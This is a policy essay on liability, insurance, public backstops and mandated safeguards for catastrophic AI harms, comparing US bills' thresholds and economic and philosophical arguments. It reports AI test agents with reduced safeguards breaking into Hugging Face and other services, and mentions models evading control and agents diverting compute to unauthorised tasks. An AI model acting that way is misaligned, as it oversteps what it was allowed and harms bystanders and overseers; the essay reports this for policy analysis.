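# When public liability, insurance or mandated safeguards are justified for catastrophic AI harms

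## What counts as a catastrophic AI harm, and what can governments do about it?

A catastrophic AI harm is mass death or injury, or damage of about a billion dollars or more, that an AI system causes or helps to cause in one event or a linked series. The most likely source is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The victims may have had no dealings with that company. Governments have four main options. They can make developers pay victims, require them to carry insurance, promise public money for the largest losses, or mandate precautions in advance. The United States has used versions of all four for nuclear power.

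An incident in July 2026 raised the same questions on a much smaller scale. Models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew whose model was responsible, and OpenAI said the following week that its own models were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and adds that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Another technology company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had entered its systems too, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI put the total at four accounts on four publicly available services, which it did not name.

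Hugging Face was a bystander to the test. As far as anyone has reported, it had no contract with OpenAI covering one, which is where two businesses would normally settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full execution traces, the complete record of what they did. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to Lotz in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group wants a court to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the case meritless, as Constantin wrote in *OpenAI lawsuit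 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

### Three sizes of harm

The $100 million is the amount requested, not a measured loss, but a company of OpenAI's size could pay it. This is the first size of harm, where the company that caused the loss can afford to compensate the victims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. An AI company can therefore sometimes cover a loss above the billion-dollar threshold used in most of the legal definitions. Insurance adds little at this level. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and the specialist AI policies that CSIS surveyed pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

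Some harms are larger than the responsible developer can pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer causes $100 billion of harm, carries $300 million of insurance, and could raise $20 billion by selling everything it owns. The victims would receive $20.3 billion, about 20 cents for each dollar they lost, and would bear the remaining $79.7 billion themselves unless the state paid it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The size of harm at which this happens depends on who caused it. A leading developer might survive a $2 billion loss that would bankrupt a start-up that had adapted a freely downloadable model.

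In its summary *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, warns of failures of this second size, which "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A deployer is a business or person that uses a developer's model. The list leaves out the state, and a rich state could absorb large losses.

The third size is harm so great that nobody could be compensated, because the victims and everyone who might claim on their behalf are dead, or because the courts, banks and governments that would handle the payments have stopped working. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen that killed most of humanity would be such a case. A permanent loss of human control over AI systems might be another. Neither more money nor a richer defendant would help. The line between the second and third sizes is blurred,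 because even in a small accident the payment for a death goes to relatives, not to the person who died. If a disaster killed ten million people in one country, the rest of the world could still send money to the survivors.

### Where legal texts draw the line

Legislators define catastrophic harm by deaths, injuries and dollar losses rather than by these three sizes. Four American texts show how much their definitions vary.

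The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a draft bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would instead shield developers from liability for "critical harms" if they met certain conditions. SB 3444 is not law, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the official record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

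California's SB 53 is the only one of the four that a legislature has enacted. Its text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic *risk*, not a harm, and that definition determines what developers must assess and disclose. The newest text is a federal draft that Anthropic has shown to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained it in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the wording of its threshold.

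| Text | People | Money | Other conditions | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 deaths, or 500 people with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion of property damage | One event or a twelve-month total; significant disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies, with no number attached | Victims can claim against the developer |
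| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it | The developer may escape liability |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, involving expert help with such a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control | Developers must assess, publish and report |
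| Anthropic's draft, as reported | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | The government can seek to block a model |

The dollar thresholds are nearly the same. The definitions differ in how many people must be harmed and, even more, in the conditions attached to these thresholds, as three hypothetical cases show.

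In the first case, a medical assistant that runs on a frontier model recommends wrong doses, doctors approve them, and three patients die in each of 50 hospitals over ten months. The 150 deaths pass the model bill's threshold, which applies to the total harm from one developer's models over a year. They do not count under SB 53, which requires a single incident and a cause from its list. They would probably not count in Illinois, because the doctors' approval looks like meaningful human intervention.

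In the second case, a chemical attack planned with a model's expert help seriously injures 60 people and kills none. SB 53 covers a risk of that kind. The Illinois bill does not, because it requires at least 100 casualties, and the model bill would require 500 injuries. Anthropic's draft has the same casualty threshold as SB 53, but its reported list of weapons includes biological weapons and not chemical ones.

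The third case is a cyberattack that leaves a region without power for several days. Forty people die and businesses lose $5 billion in trade, but the equipment survives. The model bill counts this as a catastrophe because of its infrastructure clause. Whether SB 53 does depends on whether lost trade is "damage to, or loss of, property". Under the statute, property can be intangible, but the text doesn't specify whether that includes lost trade, so a court would have to decide.

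The model bill counts the dead and the injured separately, which produces odd results. An accident that killed 99 people and injured 499 would fall outside the bill unless it also did enough damage to property or infrastructure, even though those 598 people are almost six times the Illinois headcount. The legislative findings in SB 53 and the model bill give no reason for choosing 50 and 100 respectively. The numbers look like conventions, and SB 53's has spread to other proposals. Anthropic (2026), in the policy framework that preceded its draft, recommended a definition in line with SB 53's. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in June uses the same 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

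A low threshold also does not necessarily make a law strict. Lowering the number of deaths in the model bill would give more victims a claim, while lowering it in SB 3444 would protect developers from claims by more victims. Anthropic's threshold does not determine who pays. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes it as the point at which the government may block a release, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not in itself give a developer immunity.

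The draft's wording may still change. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, has "injuring" where Politico has "seriously injuring", a difference that could matter a great deal after an accident. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), called the text a translation of the company's ideas into legislative language and said it leaves out some of what the company wants in law.

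The Hugging Face breach resembles the causes listed in SB 53, which include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, but the harm was far too small to qualify. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and even the sum that Hugging Face asked for is a tenth of the dollar threshold.

### The four measures

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A person who has suffered a loss sues whoever they think is responsible. They must prove that the defendant caused the loss and how large it was, and under many rules they must also prove that the defendant was careless. If they succeed, the court orders a payment meant to put them, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the harm. Many claims are settled before that point. Hugging Face would have struggled to identify a defendant during the days when it knew that an AI agent had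 broken in but not whose agent it was. The traces it later requested are the kind of record a court would want to see. Liability can also encourage companies to be careful before any harm occurs, but only to the extent that they expect to have to pay.

"Public liability" here means a duty to compensate members of the public, including people who were never the developer's customers. It does not mean losses that taxpayers bear.

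Compulsory insurance requires a developer to hold a policy before it operates, and the policy pays after a harm occurs. Under an ordinary liability policy, a company pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays claims against the company up to a limit. The company usually bears the first part of any loss itself, which insurers call the retention. For example, if a policy has a retention of $5 million and $50 million of cover above it, and a court awards victims $80 million, the company pays the first $5 million and the insurer pays the next $50 million. The remaining $25 million falls on the company, or on the victims if the company has nothing left.

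The insurer can afford this because it collects premiums from many companies and expects only a few to make claims in any one year. If a thousand companies each face a 1 per cent annual chance of a $50 million claim, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $500 million, and can set premiums to cover that. This works only if the claims are largely independent. CSIS points out that a single failure in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once among otherwise unconnected customers. In this hypothetical example, a thousand simultaneous claims would cost $50 billion.

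A public backstop is a government's commitment, made before any harm occurs, to pay losses above what companies and private insurers cover. This is the measure under which taxpayers may carry part of the loss. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents.

Mandated safeguards are precautions that the law requires before or during operation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it gives frontier developers in general 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic's draft bill would go further in one respect by providing a way to keep a model off the market. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s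 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

A law that mandates safeguards may not give victims a right to sue. California, New York and, most recently, Illinois (with SB 315) have passed laws on frontier models that only the state attorney general can enforce, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If a developer broke California's SB 53 and hurt someone, that person would have to bring and prove a damages claim under some other law.

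## Why can people not protect themselves against these harms?

Most business risks need no special law, because a company and its customers can settle on a price that reflects what might go wrong, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. A catastrophic AI harm would fall largely on people who had no part in the deal, which economists call an externality. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, describes OpenAI selling a product at a price that leaves out the risk to everyone except the buyer and seller. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the Hugging Face breach as an example of an externality.

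### A release that pays its developer and costs everyone else

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is deciding whether to release a model now or after six more months of safety work. Early release earns the developer an extra $2 billion and is worth an extra $3 billion to users. It also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $10 trillion. That is an expected loss of $10 billion, so early release leaves society $5 billion worse off on average. The developer still releases the model early because it gains $2 billion. In 999 cases out of 1,000, early release causes no disaster and the decision looks sensible afterwards.

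The developer would suffer in the disaster too. If the company is worth $500 billion, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $500 million, which still leaves $1.5 billion of the $2 billion profit. The company would have to be worth $2 trillion for its expected loss to equal the profit. Weil accepts that people who destroyed the world would die with it, but he doubts that they feel the prospect of their own deaths as strongly as the deaths of eight billion others.

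Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build the same gap into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage continues. Waiting has value because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A firm should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. The trouble is that the firm counts only the damage it would bear itself, $\gamma$, and ignores the rest of the total damage, $\delta$. The expected loss that it leaves out is

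$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. $Q_N$ is the quality of the new technology, $g_N$ is its growth rate and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. A tax of $\tau$ would lead the firm to make the socially optimal choice.

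Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative values include a 20 per cent initial chance that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster. Suppose the yearly damage in a sector would be four times output and the firm would bear half of it. Under their formulas, with the slower of their two growth rates, the firm switches to the technology after about 29 years, but the best date for society is about year 40. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms.

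The conclusion that firms move too fast depends partly on assuming that each firm keeps the full value of what it produces. Real developers do not, which weakens their incentive to release early. If early release also brought $6 billion of benefits to people who never use the model, perhaps through cheaper medicines, society would gain a net $1 billion despite the risk. A developer that earns nothing from those benefits could be too cautious.

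Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when the two errors cancel for a developer with no rivals. They cancel when the harm the developer does not pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals users' gain divided by the developer's profit. In the example, users gain one and a half times as much as the developer. If the developer expected to pay $4 trillion of the $10 trillion loss, outsiders would bear the other $6 trillion, which is also one and a half times as much, and the developer would release the model exactly when society gained from it. If it had to pay the whole $10 trillion, it would refuse any release with a risk above 0.02 per cent, although society would gain at any risk below 0.05 per cent. A developer can therefore make the right choice without facing the entire loss, but a company with assets of $20 billion could not pay even $4 trillion.

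Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that markets can invest either too much or too little in AI. In his model, AI agents divert some of a firm's computing power to unauthorised tasks, and the total amount diverted raises the risk of a loss to everyone. Market prices limit diversion to some extent, because it makes the remaining useful work more valuable. But each investor ignores their own effect on the shared risk, which can lead to too much investment in AI in an economy with one sector. In Pinter's two-sector example, more AI in one sector makes the other's output scarcer and more expensive. Agents in the second sector return to useful work and total diversion falls, so the market had invested too little in the first. This is a counterexample rather than an estimate, but it is a reason to be careful about taxing AI in every sector.

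### Could the public pay developers to wait?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can resolve an externality themselves if bargaining is easy. If one person owned everything that the $10 trillion disaster would destroy, that person would pay up to $10 billion to stop the early release, and a little over $5 billion would be enough to compensate the developer and its users. If the law instead required the owner's consent, the developer and its users could offer at most $5 billion and the owner would want at least $10 billion, so the early release still wouldn't happen. The law would affect only whether the owner has to pay to prevent it.

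If the same expected loss were spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's share would be $1.25. Finding out that the model exists would cost more than that. Anyone who paid the developer for more safety would protect everyone else as well, so each person does best by letting others pay. If the law required everyone's consent, any one person could demand a huge payment for theirs. People not yet born cannot negotiate. Paying one developer would also buy little safety if a rival released a similar model the next month, or if other companies learned that they could get paid by announcing dangerous projects.

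AI itself may make bargaining easier. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers AI agents that dramatically reduce transaction costs by searching, negotiating and transacting for their owners. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines such agents agreeing on a fee for a diesel truck to use a street where a child has asthma. Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that the scheme fails for catastrophic risks, since someone planning to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with".

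That reason covers terrorists but not developers, who are market participants. Agents might well collect $1.25 from each of eight billion people at almost no cost. But an agent loyal to its owner would advise letting other people pay, which is a harder problem. Krier proposes a bargaining club with rules that reward honesty to deal with hold-outs among a group of homeowners, but a club that people can decline to join does not solve this problem for the whole world. Bargainers would also need to know roughly how dangerous the model is.

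### What developers know, and what nobody knows

Two gaps in knowledge make it hard for people to protect themselves. One is between developers and everyone else. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how they behaved in tests and which safeguards it has switched off. Hugging Face, for example, could not have known what OpenAI was testing. In a negotiation, the developer could also exaggerate the danger to raise its price or play it down to avoid restrictions. Disclosure rules and outside inspections can narrow this gap.

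They do much less about risks that the developer cannot estimate either. In the example, early release benefits society if the chance of disaster is below 0.05 per cent and harms it if the chance is higher. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent would reach opposite conclusions, and it would take a long time to learn from experience who was right. The chance of 1,000 releases without a disaster is about 37 per cent if the first person is right and 90 per cent if the second is.

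Published figures also vary widely. Acemoglu and Lensman take the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and double it to allow for lesser disasters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses 75 per cent for development at full speed, a judgment from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan then repeats the main calculations with 25 per cent. The figures cover different events over different periods, so they are not directly comparable, and Gan says his are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

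This uncertainty also affects which developer goes first. If five developers make honest guesses about the same danger, the one with the lowest guess has the least reason to wait. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls this a winner's curse, in which the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the worst outcomes. Trout is a research fellow at a company that insures AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

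### Why developers race when they might prefer to wait

Safety research helps a developer's rivals as well as the developer that pays for it. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour costs $300 million to develop and would be worth $200 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $700 million after covering the cost, yet none would pay for it alone. Trout therefore expects developers to chronically underinvest in safety research.

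Safety research also takes computing power from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 per cent to serving customers and 5 per cent to safety. In the 75 per cent scenario, shifting some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 per cent. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. A developer that did this alone would risk losing customers to its rivals, while everyone would share the added safety.

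Competition can push companies into a race that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody raced. Suppose, again with invented figures, that joining a race gives a company a one-in-ten chance of a $500 billion prize, worth $50 billion on average. The company already faces an expected cost of $100 billion from a disaster caused by the other entrants, and its own entry raises that cost to $110 billion. It joins because joining leaves it $60 billion worse off than if nobody raced, while staying out leaves it $100 billion worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this happens once the number of companies passes a critical level. With more companies, a larger share of the industry's resources also goes to speed and a smaller share to safety.

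Gan's model of the AI race compares three competing developers with the same three under a common rule. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they race. Under the common rule that is best for their joint finances, it would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4.1 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the prize for winning. Without that prize, a developer would accept a month's delay to reduce cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.0075. When racing, the developers do not slow down even though an extra month would reduce the hazard by 0.083, eleven times as much.

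Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that racing developers go at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies are racing. The comparison with 69 months is more informative because the common rule counts only what the developers themselves stand to gain or lose, so even companies with no concern for the public would want to slow down if they could all do it together.

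It is less clear how much one company can achieve by slowing down first. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only some of the safety that a common rule would bring. Dziuda and her co-authors are more hopeful. A company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to an account of their work by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the industry's latest promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not test either prediction.

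Fear of disaster could restrain companies even if they make no promise to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other's progress and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the danger is great enough, they cannot both keep racing, because each would do better by holding back. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

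The low-risk case is the more worrying one for the public. A 0.1 per cent chance of ruin may not slow a company down, but in the example it costs outsiders $10 billion. Some disasters would also leave competitors unharmed. A cyberattack that bankrupted one developer might send its customers to another.

Companies also have reason to be careful because they want to protect their reputations. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the later one at Chernobyl damaged the whole nuclear industry, and Trout expects a serious AI accident to do the same to AI companies. But if all of them would share the damage, each has an incentive to let the others pay for prevention.

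Customers can also demand safety, and Trout reports that business buyers are wary enough of new AI products that start-ups sell insurance to reassure them. But these buyers mostly want to avoid harm to themselves. A hospital will pay for a model that gets doses right, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a distant city. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that different commercial strategies may increase or reduce users' demand for safety.

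### What can one person do?

People can avoid some ordinary AI harms by not relying on AI. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical advice can ignore it. To escape a catastrophe, the same person would also have to avoid every hospital, bank and power company that an AI failure or attack might reach. Preparation helps in smaller cases. If a cyberattack cuts off electricity for several days, stored water and a spare battery for medical equipment could save a life, and a business can keep backups. An engineered pandemic is much harder to prepare for, because a household would have to isolate itself before anyone knew there was a reason to.

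A contract can protect the people who sign it. A bank that buys access to a model might negotiate compensation for its own losses, if it is a large enough customer. People who live near a power station that the same model helps to sabotage have no contract with the developer and nothing to offer in exchange for one. Even the bank can recover only as much as the developer is able to pay.

Households would struggle to protect themselves through savings. If the $10 trillion loss fell equally on 20 million households, each would lose $500,000. At a 0.1 per cent risk, the expected loss per household is only $500, which many could afford. But a household that relies on savings needs the full $500,000, held somewhere the disaster does not reach. A family whose wealth is in its home and a local business could lose both on the same day.

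Insurance would normally cover the $500,000 loss for a premium of $500 plus expenses. But here all 20 million households would claim at once. Insurers would owe $10 trillion after collecting $10 billion in premiums, which is one reason they avoid such risks.

Even if an insurer could pay every claim, the households would have spent $10 billion to cover a danger the developer created. The developer would pay none of that and would still earn $2 billion by releasing early, so it would have no more reason to wait than before.

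## Does that justify government compulsion?

That alone does not justify compulsion. Even when a developer has commercial reasons to take too much risk, a government may choose a bad rule or enforce a good one badly. All four measures also raise a moral question because they force somebody to do something. Liability, compulsory insurance and mandated safeguards impose duties on developers, while a public backstop makes taxpayers pay, though they may have had no more say in a model's release than its victims did.

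### When may the state restrict a risky act?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain adults to protect other people, but not for the adults' own good. A "definite risk of damage" to the public is enough to give society authority over an act, and that would cover releasing a model that could shut down hospitals. But Mill did not think that harm to others always justifies interference. A candidate who wins a job disappoints the rest, and society allows it because people in general benefit from open competition. Mill would likewise permit a developer to bankrupt its rivals by selling a better model.

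Mill would have banned poisons if people bought them only to commit murder. Because poisons also have innocent uses, he rejected a ban. He also rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make some legitimate purchases impossible and all of them expensive. He accepted warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. His argument therefore supports punishment after a harm and light precautions before it, but prohibition only for products with no legitimate use.

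A frontier model has many legitimate uses, so Mill's approach to poisons would seem to favour records over bans. But a poison register works mainly by making poisoners easier to catch, which is a poor substitute for prevention if one misuse could kill a million people.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick starts from individual rights, which he pictures as a boundary around each person, and asks why the law should ever prohibit crossing that boundary if whoever crosses it pays full compensation afterwards. One answer is that money may not make up for some injuries. Another is that people would be afraid, and those who escaped injury would get nothing for their fear. Someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month, and will pay them $2,000 if so, still spends the month afraid. The person responsible might also be unable to pay. A release that could start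 a pandemic raises all of these problems.

Yet a ban on every risk that people have not agreed to would stop trains and mines. Nozick considers allowing a risky activity if those who run it pay either the people they injure or everyone they expose to the risk, whether or not anything goes wrong. He thinks that paying everyone is fairer but would be enormously costly to arrange. He also cannot say how small a risk must be before someone may impose it freely. In the natural-rights tradition he works in, even stealing a penny is a violation, so there is no obvious minimum. This is a serious gap for AI because estimates of the danger differ widely.

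Some people who take risks have neither the money nor the insurance to pay for damage they might cause. Nozick is reluctant to forbid everything they do, since many ordinary activities put others at some risk. As a compromise, he proposes that people who gain safety from a ban must sometimes compensate those who lose by it. If the law stops someone with epilepsy from driving, the people it protects should compensate the driver for disadvantages such as the cost of taxis. But residents who stop a nearby factory from using a very dangerous process owe the manufacturer nothing, because it can still make money in other ways. A developer that has to postpone one release looks more like the manufacturer than the driver.

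Nozick, famous for defending a minimal state, thus supports payment for some risks and prohibition for others. Other libertarians do not think he has justified even that state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. Someone who agrees with Warren could still think the residents may stop the factory, but not that a government may do it for them.

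### Who should pay when a risk is worth taking?

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) gives a reason to make people compensate those they harm even when doing so does not benefit society. Fletcher criticises the view that victims should recover only when a risk was unreasonable, meaning that its costs exceeded its benefits. On that view, if releasing an AI system early brought society a net gain of $1 billion, even after counting the chance of disaster, the victims of a disaster would get nothing. Fletcher would make the developer compensate them if it had exposed them to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed on it.

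In his example, when a plane crashes into a house, the owner can recover damages without proving that the pilot was negligent, because houses pose no danger to planes. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so one who sues the other has to prove negligence. Two frontier developers in a race are in roughly the same position as the pilots, but a farmer who has never trained a model is in the homeowner's position.

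Fletcher supports compensation but not prohibition. He thinks society may often need to distribute risks unevenly, and that compensation can substitute for the security people lose. But if the developer cannot pay, or the victims are dead, nothing replaces that security, and there is less reason to let the activity continue.

Fletcher also excuses defendants who could not have known about the danger. He discusses a case in which blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young. The Utah Supreme Court rejected the farm's claim because nobody would have anticipated this. A developer that had published warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons could hardly plead ignorance of that danger. But if its model failed in a way nobody had imagined, the developer might be excused, and the victims would then receive nothing from it.

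Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care whether risks are reciprocal. He thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. For catastrophic AI harms, the ability to avoid the risk also favours making developers pay, because they can delay a release while bystanders can do very little. The benefits are a less clear reason to make developers pay, because bystanders may share them.

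### Does the chance of catastrophe justify more?

Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning but accepted some safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he says that private property works well only when owners pay for the damage they do to others. Where they cannot be charged for it, as with factory smoke, he accepts direct regulation. He also accepts bans on certain poisonous substances, or requirements for special precautions in their use. He insists that the rules apply equally to all producers and not become a hidden way of controlling prices and quantities. If a rule meets those conditions, Hayek thinks the only question is whether its benefits exceed its costs.

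Hayek also wants the state to help the victims of earthquakes and floods, which people can neither prevent nor prepare for. He makes a strong case for state-organised insurance where help does not usually weaken people's efforts to avoid the harm. A family could do little to prevent an engineered pandemic, whatever the state had promised them, but a developer could do a lot, and might do less if it expected taxpayers to pay. An earthquake also has no owner who could be charged for the damage. Hayek's reasons therefore support helping the victims of an AI disaster, but not excusing the developer from paying.

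The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on unproven dangers. Its strong form requires regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to do significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this form as "literally paralyzing" because regulation creates risks too. For example, delaying a dangerous AI model might also delay a cure. Sunstein accepts the weak form, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for doing nothing. His example in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) is the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which applies the weak form to cost-effective measures.

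Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) goes further for catastrophes and recommends precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds that when a harm cannot be undone, regulators should buy an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For example, a law could make a developer run a new model on its own computers for six months before letting anyone download it, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. These arguments support safeguards and temporary prohibition much more than payment for harm.

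An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to a "maximin" strategy, in which policymakers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a non-trivial chance of human extinction justifies an international duty to regulate, and criticizes existing rules for covering only narrower risks such as privacy and consumer safety. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive, argues that governments cannot wait for an AI catastrophe to become obvious, as an oil spill does, because by then it may be too late to respond.

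In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions AI, Sunstein himself sees serious problems with maximin, though he calls it tempting when nobody can assign probabilities. The rule considers only the worst outcome, so a tiny improvement in that outcome would outweigh any loss of ordinary benefits. It might not even favour caution. Allowing a model could end in mass death, but so could banning it, if the model would have helped to stop a natural pandemic.

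### Would a real government do better?

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz warned against what he called the nirvana approach, which compares a flawed market with an ideal, and urged economists to compare arrangements that could really exist. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his names for the mistakes that the approach invites. Assuming that a regulator will succeed because the market has failed is "the grass is always greener fallacy". Counting the disasters that a six-month delay might prevent, but not what users lose by waiting, is "the fallacy of the free lunch". Proposing a plan that works only if inspectors never want a job at the companies they inspect is the "people could be different" fallacy.

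The actual US government is not an ideal regulator. The Progressive reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the National Institute of Standards and Technology's budget by more than 40 per cent, and that its March 2026 framework calls for faster deployment and for overriding state AI laws. The magazine presents this as evidence that the public needs more protection. It also supports Demsetz's point, since the same government would have to enforce a federal safety law.

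Regulation may also protect the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz thought the monopolies to worry about were those that governments create by keeping new firms out. His examples include American rules that restricted new airlines and held back cable television. Hayek similarly criticises established producers who use regulation to exclude weaker competitors. Suppose a safety licence for AI developers cost $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion of revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank could not. The rule would apply to both equally, as Hayek requires, and still reduce competition. Legislators can lessen this problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

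An industry can also use its influence to keep rules weak, but companies have even more influence when there are no rules. The Progressive notes that twelve frontier companies published voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, and a company can rewrite its own framework without anyone's approval.

Another objection is that officials do not know enough. In a passage on the website of FEE, a free-market group, Hayek argues that civilisation advances through happy accidents, which depend on people deliberately taking risks. An official who blocks a model cannot know what discoveries it would have led to. This is a good reason to leave room for experiments, but people can learn from a failed experiment only if enough of them survive it. Mill thought the public is usually wrong when it interferes in purely personal conduct, but judges better when its own interests are at stake. People who know little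 about machine learning can still judge how much danger they would accept for a better chatbot, if somebody tells them honestly what the danger is.

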